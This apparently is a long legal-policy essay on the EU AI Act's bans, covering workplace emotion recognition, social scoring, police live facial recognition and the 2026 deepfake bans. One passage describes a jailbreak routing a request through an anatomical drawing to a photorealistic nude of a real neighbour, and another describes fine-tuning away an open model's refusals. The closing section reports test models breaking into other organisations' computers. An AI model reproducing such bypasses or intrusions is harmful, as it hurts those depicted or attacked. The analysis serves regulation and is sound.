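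A call centre in the EU could probably keep much of this by analysing a transcript instead of the voice. The Commission applies point (f) only to inferences from biometric data, such as facial expressions, voices or typing patterns, and not to analysis of written text. An employee could still lose pay because software judged from her words that she was impatient. But a court could reject this workaround, because the text of point (f) does not mention biometric data. The Commission takes that condition from the Act's separate definition of an emotion recognition system.

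Employers might also use the exceptions for medical and safety reasons to relabel existing systems, for example by describing a stress monitor as a safety device. The Commission would allow such a monitor for people working with dangerous machines or chemicals, but not for general monitoring of stress or burnout, and it would forbid any use of the data to judge performance. It also allows emotion recognition for staff training if the results do not affect the employment relationship, although point (f) contains no such exception. To verify that, an inspector would need to know how managers decide on promotions, so enforcing a ban that seemed to depend only on a place would again require records from inside the company.

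### A ban on something nobody does

Critics of the social scoring ban say it forbids something nobody in Europe does. This is largely true of the most extreme case in the European Commission's guidelines, a government that rates citizens on their friendships, what they buy and whether they pay bills on time, and restricts travel, housing and jobs for those with low scores. *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025), a scholarly chapter, also describes Article 5 as having a "limited restrictive scope". When the Future of Privacy Forum wrote its analysis, no authority had announced any action under the ban.

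The Dutch and Polish cases show that European governments have used narrower forms of scoring. They also support a more serious criticism, that other laws already forbid what the ban covers. Human rights law ended SyRI, the fraud register was found to violate data protection law, and constitutional law ended the Polish scheme, all without Article 5.

Defenders of the ban can answer that those laws were applied after the systems had been in use, whereas Article 5 also forbids providers from selling such systems. The prospect of a large fine may deter a software company that would otherwise leave the legal risk to its customers. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it because nobody can count the systems that companies decided not to build.

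Defenders can also argue that the ban marks the upper limit of the high-risk tier, which includes many scoring systems for credit and public benefits. The Commission adds that meeting that tier's requirements may help keep a system out of the ban. But the amending law of July 2026 postponed those requirements while leaving the existing bans in force, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the date when deployers must begin checking how such systems affect fundamental rights.

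### Models without a single context

Qualifying words would cause more trouble in a frontier red line. A ban on models designed "solely" for cyberattacks would not cover any frontier model, because they also write letters and explain tax forms. A list of forbidden places would not work much better. A company knows that its call centre is a workplace, but the provider of a general-purpose model often cannot tell whether a question about a virus comes from a vaccine laboratory or from someone planning an attack.

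Rules that depend on context therefore suit deployers better, because deployers know where and why they use a system. A prohibition on providers needs a trigger that they can check without knowing the user, such as whether the model, in a fixed set of tests, gives usable instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. If legislators want to allow vaccine laboratories to have those instructions, they should require providers to verify who is asking before granting access, so that a user cannot qualify simply by claiming a good purpose.

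## Bans with exceptions: live facial recognition by police

Point (h) restricts police use of live facial recognition, but each government decides whether its own police may use the exceptions. It is the most elaborate ban in Article 5. It lists three permitted purposes, and Article 5(2) to (7) add the conditions for using these exceptions.

### What the ban covers

The legal term is "real-time remote biometric identification". Biometric identification means comparing features such as someone's face, voice or gait with a database to find out who the person is. It is remote if people take no active part in it, for example when a ceiling camera picks them out of a crowd. It is real-time if the system captures, compares and identifies without significant delay. Point (h) applies only to its use in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement.

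The European Commission reads "publicly accessible" broadly in its guidelines. A concert hall counts even though visitors need a ticket, but border checkpoints, prisons and online chat rooms do not. Law enforcement means preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes and carrying out sentences, and a private company can do it on behalf of the police. A shopping centre that uses live facial recognition to look for shoplifters therefore breaches point (h) if the police have entrusted it with the search, but not if it acts on its own initiative.

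Delay is the hardest element to define, because the same cameras and software can often identify people either live or later. The Commission considers a delay significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the camera captured them. Police are identifying people in real time if they scan everyone entering a concert, but not if they search the recording after the concert to find out who attacked someone.

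Different laws govern the uses that resemble the banned one:

| Use | Example | What governs it |
|---|---|---|
| Live identification by or for the police in public | Police scan a crowd for a suspect | Point (h): banned except for three purposes |
| Delayed identification by the police | Police search last night's recordings | The high-risk tier and data protection law |
| Verifying one person's identity | An airport gate compares a traveller with their passport | Mainly data protection law |
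| Live identification outside law enforcement | A hotel recognises its VIP guests | The high-risk tier and data protection law |
| Use exclusively for national security | An intelligence service follows a foreign agent | National law, outside the Act |

Data protection law often stops private uses that point (h) does not cover. The Dutch data protection authority, for instance, warned a supermarket that used live facial recognition against shoplifters. A court in Marseille rejected a facial recognition trial at two schools, partly because badges would have controlled access just as well.

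Article 26(10) sets the main rules for delayed identification by police. Police looking for a suspect need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority within 48 hours, unless they are making a first identification of a potential suspect from verifiable facts linked to the offence. They may not run untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of crime or a missing person. But these rules are part of the high-risk tier, which legislators have postponed to December 2027. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, a guide from a network of digital rights groups, argues that police may not use delayed identification at all until national law meets the Act's conditions. If courts disagree, data protection and human rights law will be the main limits on police use until December 2027.

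### The three permitted purposes

Police may use live identification only where it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- to search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable;
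- to locate or identify a person suspected of an offence listed in Annex II of the Act, if the maximum sentence for it in that country is at least four years.

The list of offences in Annex II has 16 entries, including terrorism, murder, rape, drug trafficking, sabotage and environmental crime. In one of the European Commission's examples, police have eyewitness descriptions of a burglar and run live facial recognition in one neighbourhood for one weekend. The search is targeted and limited, but it is illegal because burglary is not on the list. On this point the ban works as a bright-line rule, since an inspector only has to check whether the offence is listed.

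The requirement to search for a "specifically targeted individual" is closer to a standard, because someone has to judge how good the police's reasons were. Police may not scan the visitors to a city festival in the hope of catching anyone with an outstanding warrant, but they may be allowed to scan them if they have a photograph of one wanted drug trafficker and reason to believe he will be there. They do not always need a name. If a terrorist group is planning an attack at a known time and place, police can search for any of its members whose faces are in their database. A force that collected a photograph and a vague tip for each of fifty wanted people could come close to the festival scan that the Commission forbids.

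### From the request to the annual report

Suppose police in Turin believe that a kidnapper is about to put a nine-year-old girl on a train. Under Article 5, they may search for her with live facial recognition only if Italy has passed a law that allows it for abductions. The police must also have assessed how the system affects fundamental rights, including those of passers-by, and registered the system in a non-public part of an EU database.

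They then need permission for this particular search from a court or an independent administrative authority. In their request, they have to show why the search is necessary and limit it to the girl, certain stations and a certain period. The judge weighs the harm she might suffer without the search against its effect on everyone the cameras will scan. The Commission does not consider a prosecutor who supervises the investigation independent enough to decide this.

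If the train leaves in ten minutes, the police may start at once and request authorisation within 24 hours. Registration can also wait. If the judge refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the images and results. But if the system had already led them to somebody other than the girl, they would still know where that person was. Article 5(3) does not specify whether they may act on that knowledge.

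A match alone cannot justify a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone, such as imprisoning the man travelling with the girl. After the search, the police notify the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority. Both authorities report annually to the Commission, which publishes a combined report.

The national reports must state how many requests for authorisation were decided and how many were granted. Neither these notifications nor the Commission's report may contain sensitive operational data, and the Commission thinks this restriction could exclude the locations and cameras involved. Readers could therefore learn, for example, that judges approved 40 of 42 searches, but not that 30 of those took place around the same mosque. The figures would also omit any search that the police did not report.

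Automatic logs could expose unreported searches. The Act requires live identification systems to record when each use starts and ends, and the Commission expects police to show these logs to the judge to prove that they made an urgent request within 24 hours. But the logging requirement is also one of the rules for high-risk systems, which do not apply until December 2027. Until then, whether such logs exist depends largely on national law and on what the police choose to record.

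### National security

Article 2(3) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes from the Act, whether the user is a spy agency, a police force or a private contractor. A government that relies on this exclusion does not need a judge's permission under Article 5, and the use does not appear in the annual reports.

The word "exclusively" is the main limit. According to the European Commission, a system initially outside the Act falls under it, and needs authorisation, once someone uses it for law enforcement. But terrorism is both a crime and a threat to national security. If an intelligence service scans an airport for a suspected bomber and passes the match to the police, who arrest him, lawyers could dispute whether the scan was a law enforcement search.

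In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about telecommunications data, the EU Court of Justice held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security. But a court can examine that claim about live facial recognition only if somebody finds out about the scan and brings a case.

### Italy's authorising law

Italy is the clearest example of a member state that has passed an authorising law since the ban took effect. Its Legislative Decree 160, in force since 30 September 2026, allows police to identify people in real time with judicial authorisation, according to the legal news report *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (NT+ Diritto, 2026). Governments must send such laws to the Commission within 30 days of adoption. The Commission has said it will publish them, but that publication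 does not confirm that they comply with the Act.

The government had sent a draft to parliament in June. On 31 July, while committees were examining it, a Commission spokesperson, asked about Italy, called the ban "a clear prohibition" with strictly limited exceptions (Eunews, 2026). Opposition parties protested outside the prime minister's office against "Italy's Big Brother". But the draft's Article 8, on live identification, essentially repeated the AI Act's exceptions, so the dispute was largely about how police would use them.

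One concern was the procedure for urgent cases. According to Libero 24x7's *Riconoscimento facciale e IA, il governo accelera e si accende lo scontro*, police could begin with only an oral message to the prosecutor's office and request authorisation within 24 hours. A memorandum to a parliamentary committee, *Osservazioni e raccomandazioni in materia di utilizzo di intelligenza artificiale* (2026), singled out this oral procedure. It also discussed an annual report to parliament and the removal of drug trafficking from the offences that justify a live search. The Act allows that removal because member states may adopt stricter rules.

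The cabinet approved the decree on 4 August with more protections. il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) lists review by both a prosecutor and a judge, a ban on permanent biometric archives, and deletion of images after seven days. *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* (Vinciguerra, 2026) also reports a stronger role for the data protection authority, but notes that the basic design did not change. The financial newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore found that the version approved that day did not make clear when police could keep images collected without the required authorisation. If a judge has refused an urgent request, Article 5(3) requires deletion whatever the decree allows.

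Italy's decree does not by itself put any camera into operation, and police still need authorisation for each search, although *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) described the change as a deployment. Any Italian figures for 2026 can cover only the last three months of the year.

The decree may have more effect on delayed identification. Article 10 of the draft dealt with retrospective searches of the faces of people who had entered places or events with particular public order needs. Rome's Olympic Stadium had a system of this kind, which could compare a suspect's face with those of all the spectators. IrpiMedia, an Italian investigative outlet, reports that the interior minister told the Senate in March 2025 that the system complied with privacy rules. About two months later, the data protection authority challenged the system and the ministry suspended it.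 The new decree could supply the legal basis the system lacked.

Elsewhere in the EU, police have used or tested related technology without such a law. France's data protection authority found that the interior ministry was not using live facial recognition in public spaces, but sent municipal police six formal notices for breaking the rules, Biometric Update reported.

### Hungary and the banned Pride march

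In March 2025, Hungary's parliament passed a law banning assemblies that break the country's rules against portraying homosexuality to minors. The obvious target was Budapest Pride. People who attended a banned assembly risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints, about €500, and the law allowed police to identify them with facial recognition.

If that identification is real-time, it is hard to see how it could be legal. Attending a march is not an offence listed in Annex II, and it is punishable by a fine, while the exception requires a possible prison sentence of at least four years. The exceptions for missing persons and imminent threats to life don't cover a peaceful march either. Whether Hungary broke the ban therefore depends mainly on how quickly the police identify people.

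Hungarian police send images to a state forensic institute, which compares them with a database. The government could argue that this is delayed identification, because officers record people first and identify them later. Rights groups, including the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, argued in 2025 that the system could return names quickly enough to count as real-time.

The Commission's test supports the rights groups if the results come back during the march. Suppose a camera captures a woman on a bridge at three o'clock and the institute returns her name at twenty past. She is still marching, so the delay is probably not significant and the search is illegal. If the police wait until Monday to process the same image, point (h) does not apply, but she receives the same fine. Someone deciding whether to attend cannot know which method the police will use, so even a delayed search can keep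 people at home.

Hungary might also argue that the ban does not apply because a banned march involves only a petty offence, and the Act defines law enforcement in terms of crimes. But that definition also includes preventing threats to public security, and the European Commission counts coercive police measures at demonstrations as crime prevention. If a court accepted Hungary's argument, police would have more freedom to identify people for minor offences than for burglary.

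A month before Hungary passed its law, the Commission published an example that resembles it. Police want to identify the organiser of a protest that nobody had registered with the city, so they compare street camera recordings with photographs on social media. The Commission concludes that Article 5 does not prohibit this, because the search is retrospective, but doubts that the search would be strictly necessary, as data protection law requires. It bases the example on *Glukhin v Russia*, in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated a peaceful protester's rights by identifying him with facial recognition. Human rights law therefore covers the retrospective searches that point (h) leaves out, but Mr Glukhin waited almost four years after his arrest for that judgment.

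The Commission said in 2025 that it was assessing the Hungarian law, but it announced no infringement proceedings over facial recognition that year. It could have taken Hungary to the Court of Justice without waiting for national authorities to gain their powers in August 2026. The march went ahead in June 2025 with more than 100,000 people, and the police later said they would not pursue the participants. So nobody had a fine to challenge in court, and a challenge might have forced a ruling on what "real-time" means.

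### Searches through other agencies and private cameras

American cities have tried bans with fewer exceptions. In 2019, San Francisco prohibited its departments from using facial recognition or information that others obtained with it. In May 2024, Douglas MacMillan reported in the *Washington Post* that the city's police had nevertheless asked outside agencies for at least five searches. The police department said none produced a match. Police in Austin, Texas, which passed its ban in 2020, received the results of at least 13 searches from a neighbouring force.

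These numbers are small, but they show that a ban on a tool is hard to enforce when officers can get the result by email. Broader wording would not have solved the problem, because San Francisco's ordinance already covered such requests. The bans may still have reduced the use of facial recognition, but nobody knows how many searches the two forces would have run without them.

New Orleans is closer to the European case because its rules had exceptions. A 2022 ordinance allowed police to use facial recognition to search for specific suspects in violent crimes, but not as a general surveillance tool. In May 2025, MacMillan and Aaron Schaffer reported in the *Washington Post* that Project NOLA, a private non-profit, had been running live facial recognition on more than 200 cameras and sending alerts to officers' phones. The alerts had played a role in at least 34 arrests since early 2023. The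 police chief had paused the alerts in April 2025.

Point (h) might not cover an arrangement like this. For a private body to count as acting on behalf of the police, the Commission expects the police to supervise it and instruct it on all major aspects. A private operator that drew up its own watchlist and alerted officers unprompted could argue that it acted for itself. In Europe it would face data protection law, which has already stopped supermarkets and football clubs from using facial recognition. But the police could still use the alerts until someone shut the network down. Legislators could close this gap by applying the ban to police who act on live matches, whoever runs the cameras.

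### Do the exceptions build what the ban was meant to prevent?

Police argue that they need live facial recognition to do their job. London's police chief, Mark Rowley, said policing would fail if it could not use technology to keep pace with criminals (Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026)). The British government credits facial recognition with helping to catch "thousands of dangerous criminals every year" (Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026)). The government also plans an independent watchdog.

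London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests and ten false alerts from live facial recognition in the year to September 2025, after scanning about 3 million faces, or roughly 3,000 for each arrest. The figures do not show how many of the arrests officers would have made anyway. They are also of little use for judging the EU's exceptions, because London's police scan crowds for long lists of wanted people, which the Commission forbids at festivals and football matches. Searches for one kidnapped child would produce far fewer arrests, though each could matter a great deal.

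Inaccuracy used to be a strong argument against police use of live facial recognition. IrpiMedia reports that a 2014 test at the Olympic Stadium scanned 22,000 fans to identify five people of interest. If a system wrongly flagged one face in 1,000, it would produce about 22 false alerts in that crowd and at most five correct ones. At the rate reported in London, about one in 300,000, it would probably produce no false alerts. Better software has therefore weakened the argument, though false alerts can still be more common for some ethnic groups than for others.

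Another objection is that the exceptions require police to build a system capable of mass surveillance, and better software does not answer it. To find a kidnapped child within minutes, the police need cameras, software and a database in place before the kidnapping. The European Commission accepts this. In one of its examples, a city installs cameras capable of live facial recognition near places of worship, doctors' offices and venues popular with gay people. Installing them does not breach the Act, and the police break the law only if they switch on indiscriminate identification.

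Legislators knew about this risk. The European Parliament voted in 2023 for a total ban, while national governments pushed for police exceptions (Biometric Update, *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*). During the negotiations, the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil liberties group, warned that police use would become "the rule and not the exception" (Biometric Update).

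Italy offers some support for that warning. In 2021 its data protection authority declared a police system called SARI Real Time unlawful because its design would have amounted to indiscriminate mass surveillance (Biometric Update). In June 2026 Italian police still used SARI only for delayed searches, according to the University of Oxford (2026). Three months later, a law allowed them to run live searches. An authority can therefore block a system for lack of a legal basis and then see the government create one. The need for a judge's approval may still keep the number of live searches low.

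A total ban would avoid this problem, but it would also prevent some searches that most people would want the police to make. The exceptions are defensible if outsiders can detect misuse, but this is where the Act's protections are weakest. The public cannot see the register, the reports depend on what the police disclose, and the duty to keep logs does not yet apply.

### When the state benefits from its own exception

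Under the Act, the market surveillance authority that enforces point (h) against the police must be the data protection authority or a body with similar independence. This can work, as Italy's authority showed when it stopped the police from using two systems. But an independent authority needs its own source of information. The law could require live recognition systems to send a sealed record of each search's time, place and target directly to the authority, which could then look for searches without a matching authorisation. The law could also bar prosecutors from using the results of unauthorised searches, so that police would gain less from searching without a judge's approval.

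It also helps if no single government can widen the exceptions. Italy could decide whether to allow live identification, but it could not add burglary to Annex II, and the Commission could object to Italy's draft by citing a text that Italy could not change on its own. The national security exclusion lacks this advantage, because the government that wants to use a system first decides whether the Act applies.

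Governments would probably want similar freedom under a frontier red line. Suppose a treaty prohibited models that can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. Intelligence agencies would want such models for spying, and defence ministries would want them for testing their own networks. If the treaty exempted all national security uses, it would not bind some of the most capable users. Its drafters could instead write a narrow exception for defensive testing, require an independent body to approve each project, and have the computing facility send its usage records directly to that body.

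## Bans on what a system can produce: sexual deepfakes

The two prohibitions that took effect on 2 December 2026, point (ba) on sexual deepfakes and point (bb) on child sexual abuse material, come closer than the rest of Article 5 to banning a capability. If the authority suspects a general image generator, it has to show that the system readily produces the forbidden material and that its safeguards are inadequate. It does not have to prove that anyone was harmed, what the provider intended or where a customer used the product. A red line on help with biological weapons would probably need a similar test.

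### From nudification apps to an amendment

A nudification app takes a photograph of a clothed person and returns a realistic nude. For its first annual review of the bans, the European Commission examined 3,791 AI incidents that an OECD database had recorded between January 2024 and May 2025. It found a considerable number that resembled prohibited practices but that Article 5 did not clearly cover. Sexual deepfakes of real people, including minors, stood out among these incidents, and the bans on manipulation did not cover them.

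When the Commission consulted governments in May 2025, most saw no need to amend the list of banned practices, partly because they had little experience of applying it.

In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs other people had posted, and the results appeared as public replies. X first limited the image tools to paying subscribers and later blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. In February, 61 data protection authorities issued a joint statement on non-consensual intimate images. According to Biometric Update's *Europe formalizes concerns about GenAI enabled nonconsensual deepfakes*, the authorities were particularly concerned about image generators built into social media platforms.

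The Commission had already proposed a suitable bill, the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act and postpone parts of it, and Spain wanted to add a ban to it. The Commission's review, which found a potential gap in the law, came out only in May 2026, after governments had been discussing drafts for months. The ban became law in July as part of the Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

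### What governments wanted to ban

The Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects 21 governments' comments on the Omnibus from February 2026. Spain, France and Ireland all supported a ban, but each described a different trigger for it.

Spain's draft covered systems that create a false appearance by placing an identifiable person in "intimate, sexual or otherwise private contexts" without explicit consent. It also required significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it. The need to prove harm also weakens the manipulation bans, but harm would have been easier to prove under Spain's draft because it included damage to dignity and reputation. Spain called its proposal a "red line" and cited Grok as the reason.

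France wanted to ban systems "designed to" generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without consent, arguing that criminal law mostly intervenes after the event and cannot keep such systems off the market. The "designed to" wording would have been easy to apply to a nudification app. But xAI could have argued that it designed Grok to answer questions, so France's ban might have missed the system that prompted Spain's.

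Ireland supported a ban on systems that "enable the generation" of such material. Read literally, that wording could cover almost every good image generator, and Ireland asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences.

Other governments worried about the procedure. Finland opposed new prohibitions in the Omnibus because they could delay its adoption and leave companies too little notice before August 2026. Belgium supported the aim but did not want it to cause a delay, and wanted to see what the Council's lawyers concluded. Slovenia warned against duplicating existing EU law. Its concern was reasonable, since the preamble to the final regulation states that the same conduct may also be a crime and that governments must not punish anyone twice for it.

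The final text dropped Spain's harm requirement. It kept a purpose test like France's for some systems. For the others, it added a test closer to Ireland's, which applies only if they lack adequate safeguards.

### The tests for providers and deployers

Article 5(1a) gives an authority two ways to show that a provider has broken either ban. The first is to show that generating the material is the system's intended purpose. Where it is not, the authority can use the second, which has several parts:

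- The system's design, training, capabilities or functions make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
- Nobody needs to make a significant technical modification to get it.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" the material, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The word "reproducible" matters for proof. An inspector who can repeat the result has evidence that does not depend on a victim, a user or an internal memo, whereas one shocking screenshot is not enough.

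Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of generating the material. An advertising agency that makes holiday posters with a badly protected image generator does not break the ban, even if the provider should never have released the generator and it produces a nude by accident. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) summarises the prohibition in three parts: selling a system for this purpose, selling one without reasonable safety measures, and using one for this purpose.

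Point (ba) covers realistic images, video, audio and similar material made without the depicted person's explicit consent. The preamble lists the body parts that count as intimate. It also explains that the person must look realistic but the setting need not, so the ban would cover a lifelike nude of a real politician on the Moon but not a cartoon of the same politician. Under Article 5(1b), the ban does not cover edits to an existing intimate picture that neither expose more of the person nor change the nature of the sexual activity, such as adjusting the brightness.

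These limits make the forbidden output fairly easy to recognise, but a good share of the Grok images that caused the scandal would probably still be legal under Article 5. Many of them showed women in bikinis or underwear, and the preamble excludes partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts.

Consent is the only element that nobody can judge from the image itself. Under the preamble, providers of systems intended to produce intimate images should therefore distribute those systems in a way that allows the depicted person's consent to be reliably collected and proved. A doctor may use such a system for diagnosis or treatment when a patient cannot consent, for instance in an emergency.

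### What counts as an adequate safeguard

Recital 12 of the amending regulation suggests measures at every stage. A provider can clean the training data, train the model to refuse, filter prompts and outputs, restrict certain uses, detect abuse and act on reports. A provider that runs the system through its own website could also track and report misuse, within the limits of privacy law.

Under the recital, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material. Because both conditions must be met, a provider cannot defend a poor filter by showing that its competitors' filters are equally poor. The state of the art also advances, so a filter that is adequate today may be inadequate in two years even if the law does not change.

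The recital's "sufficiently reduce" is weaker than the article's "reliably prevent". Suppose users ask a popular service to undress someone in an image a million times a month, and its filters stop 99.9% of the attempts. The provider could claim to have sufficiently reduced the likelihood of such images, but the service would still produce 1,000 of them a month, and a court might not call that reliable prevention. A recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it, and neither text sets a numerical threshold.

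Under Recital 12, the prohibition should not prevent providers from developing the technical ability to generate or manipulate images. A provider's duties start when it places the system on the market or puts it into service. One practical argument for this choice is that a ban on the ability itself would reach many useful models, since a model that can draw bodies for medical students and faces for portrait painters can probably combine the two. Britain has chosen differently for dedicated tools. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), guidance for police, covers new offences of making nudification tools as well as supplying them.

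The ban is harder to apply to open-weight models, because their developers publish the trained network's parameters and anyone can download the model, run it privately and change it. The regulation does not exempt open releases, but the recital requires corrective measures only where they are reasonable, given how the provider released and distributed the system. A company that hosts its own generator can quickly install a better filter, while a developer whose model is on 100,000 private computers can do little more than publish a safer version and ask people to switch.

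Testing the safeguards also has to be legal. Red-teaming means trying to make a system produce forbidden output to find its weaknesses. For adult images, testers can use photographs of consenting colleagues. No such solution exists for child sexual abuse material, where producing the output can itself be a serious crime. Under Recital 13, the ban should not prevent activities such as red-teaming and evaluation for compliance. But the exception in point (bb) applies only where national law recognises a defence, so testers may be protected in some countries but not others. Providers in a country where the law is unclear therefore have a reason to test less for this material, even though it is where failure is worst.

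### A nudification app

Suppose a website invites visitors to upload a photograph of any woman and "see what's underneath" for €5. Its advertising makes its intended purpose plain, so no inspector needs to examine its filters. Adding a box for customers to confirm that the woman agrees would not help the operator much, because the law requires her consent and a customer's tick does not demonstrate it.

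The operator might instead rename the site an "AI photo editor" and delete the slogan. The authority could then apply the second test. If the site still undresses people in photos on request, the result is foreseeable and reproducible, and the lack of safeguards is enough for a breach. This is an advantage over France's draft, under which the new marketing might have made the case much harder.

A breach is therefore easier to prove than to stop. On 3 December, the day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ apps but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites remained accessible in the EU. One day is far too short to judge enforcement, but fines may not deter small operators. The maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) points out that the lower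 of the two applies to small and medium-sized companies. A site with an annual turnover of €600,000 could be fined at most €42,000.

### A general image model with weak filters

Suppose a company sells a general image generator whose filter blocks the word "naked" but accepts "wearing nothing". An inspector uploads a photograph of a consenting colleague, tries 50 everyday phrasings and gets a realistic nude from 18 of them. The colleague's consent does not excuse the company, because the system does not check for consent and would have treated a stranger's photograph the same way.

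The company would probably lose. After Grok, an image editor's provider can't easily claim that it did not foresee such requests, and the inspector did not alter the system. If rival products refuse the same 50 prompts, the company's filter is also below the state of the art.

If one attempt in 50, or one in 5,000, produced a sexual deepfake, the outcome would be much less certain. The authority would have to decide how many attempts a determined user would make, how good the best available filters are, and whether the company could reasonably have been expected to use a better one. These are judgements, so two national authorities could reach different answers about the same product.

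The duty to correct misuse may be easier to apply. If hundreds of people report that the filter is failing and the company does nothing for a month, an inspector can establish the delay from the dates. A company that does respond must still respond adequately. Charging for a feature that undresses people, as X in effect did at first, might reduce the number of images, but subscribers can still make them.

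### The same model after a jailbreak

Suppose the company repairs the filter, and all 50 phrasings now fail. A user then finds a jailbreak, a way past the safeguards. He asks for an anatomical drawing, has the system make it photorealistic and adds his neighbour's face.

One successful jailbreak does not prove a breach by the provider, because safeguards have to be adequate, not perfect. Under the recital, however, providers should consider foreseeable circumvention that needs no significant technical modification, and typing three requests in a row needs none. The provider should have blocked a method that was already well known, and has to respond to a new one once it learns of it. An unchanged product can therefore go from legal to illegal within months because someone published a way around its safeguards.

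The user acted for a forbidden purpose, and recital 12 mentions deployers who circumvent safeguards. But the term "deployer" covers only those who use AI in a professional capacity. A blackmailer who makes such images as a business could qualify, but a man who makes them of his neighbour out of spite normally would not. Criminal law, or a civil claim by the neighbour, would have to deal with him. Private individuals are among the most obvious users of these tools, so the provider's safeguards matter more than the ban on use might suggest.

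### An open-weight model that a stranger fine-tunes

In the last case, a laboratory publishes an open-weight image model that refuses to undress people. A stranger fine-tunes the model, which means he trains it further, on a small set of pornographic examples. The refusals disappear, and he puts the new version online.

The laboratory's position depends on whether fine-tuning is a "significant technical modification", which the regulation does not define. The laboratory could argue that it is, because fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. But if someone can do it in an evening on a home computer with instructions from a forum, an authority could argue that the laboratory should have expected it and that a safeguard so easy to remove was never reliable. The laboratory's case would be even weaker if its only safeguard was a separate filter that anyone could disable by deleting a line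 of code. It would have a better defence if it had removed sexual images from the training data, because the person fine-tuning the model would then have to teach it something new.

The laboratory might also argue that Article 5 applies only to AI systems and that it published just a model. This argument is weaker if the download includes an interface or ready-made software for generating pictures.

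The stranger is the more natural target. If he sells his version as a nudification tool, he is a provider, and the tool's purpose is clear. If he is an anonymous hobbyist who gives it away, he may not be acting in the course of a commercial activity, in which case he has not legally placed anything on the market. There may then be nobody liable under Article 5 for a system that does what the ban describes.

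The treatment of open releases also creates an awkward incentive for providers to give up control of their models. A provider's duties after release depend on what it can reasonably do, so a laboratory without that control has less to correct. Legislators could have offset this by requiring stronger protection before an open release than before a hosted one. Recital 12 lets authorities consider the release strategy, but only in its discussion of corrective measures.

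### A bright line for some systems and a standard for the rest

The ban is close to a bright-line rule for systems intended to produce the banned material. For all other systems, it is a reasonableness standard that requires someone to judge what was foreseeable, significant, reasonable and adequate.

The main argument for this compromise is that a strict rule would ban too much. No filter is perfect, so a law against every system that can produce a sexual deepfake would force companies to withdraw their image generators or break the law. In *Addition to the AI Act*, a brief for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) welcomed the ban because such images overwhelmingly target women and have a "silencing effect" on them, but insisted that it should not apply to legitimate uses. The European Parliament and Council justify the interference with free expression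 and business on similar grounds. Under Recital 14, the ban concerns realistic images of identifiable people, images made with consent are permitted, and providers of general systems need only take reasonable and adequate measures.

Critics can reply that the clear rule applies to small operators and the vague one to large companies. A nudification site has almost no defence. A company with a hundred million users can hire experts to argue that its filters were state of the art, although its failures may produce far more images. The vague standard also gives honest providers little guidance. The Commission published draft guidelines when the two bans took effect, but the draft is open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

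The compromise is still better than either of the simpler drafts. A ban limited to systems intended to make such images would not have covered Grok, and a ban on everything that enables them would have been so broad that authorities could have enforced it only selectively. The Commission could make the standard less vague by publishing test prompts and a maximum failure rate, and updating both every year. Some providers would tune their filters to the published prompts, so the authority would also need to keep some test prompts secret.

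Copying this design into a frontier red line would be harder where the forbidden output is difficult to recognise. In the 2025 consultation, one government suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware. The Commission thought existing EU law seemed to cover the risk and only marked the idea for monitoring. To cover frontier models, such a ban would need something like the second test in Article 5(1a). But while an inspector can recognise a nude at a glance, the same program for breaking into a server may be used for an attack or for a routine security test.

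The tolerance for failure would also have to be lower. Sexual deepfakes harm people one at a time, so a safeguard that stops 99.9% of attempts prevents nearly all of the harm. If the output is a workable recipe for a pandemic virus, the one attempt in a thousand that succeeds could cause most of the harm. A ban on that capability should therefore state how much effort by a skilled attacker the safeguards must withstand, rather than accept safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output. It should also require proof before release that the safeguards meet this standard, particularly if the provider intends to publish the weights and so could not correct a mistake.

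## When a ban begins to apply: research, testing and release

Most of the bans in Article 5 of the AI Act begin to apply when someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. Before that, developers may build almost anything. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers, and lawyers still disagree about whether the Act applied.

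### From training to use by others

A law could begin to apply to an AI model at any of five points. A laboratory might start a large training run in January and begin testing the model's abilities in April. In June it might let its own engineers use the model to write code, which the industry calls internal deployment. It might then release the model in September, and by October a bank might be using it to answer customers.

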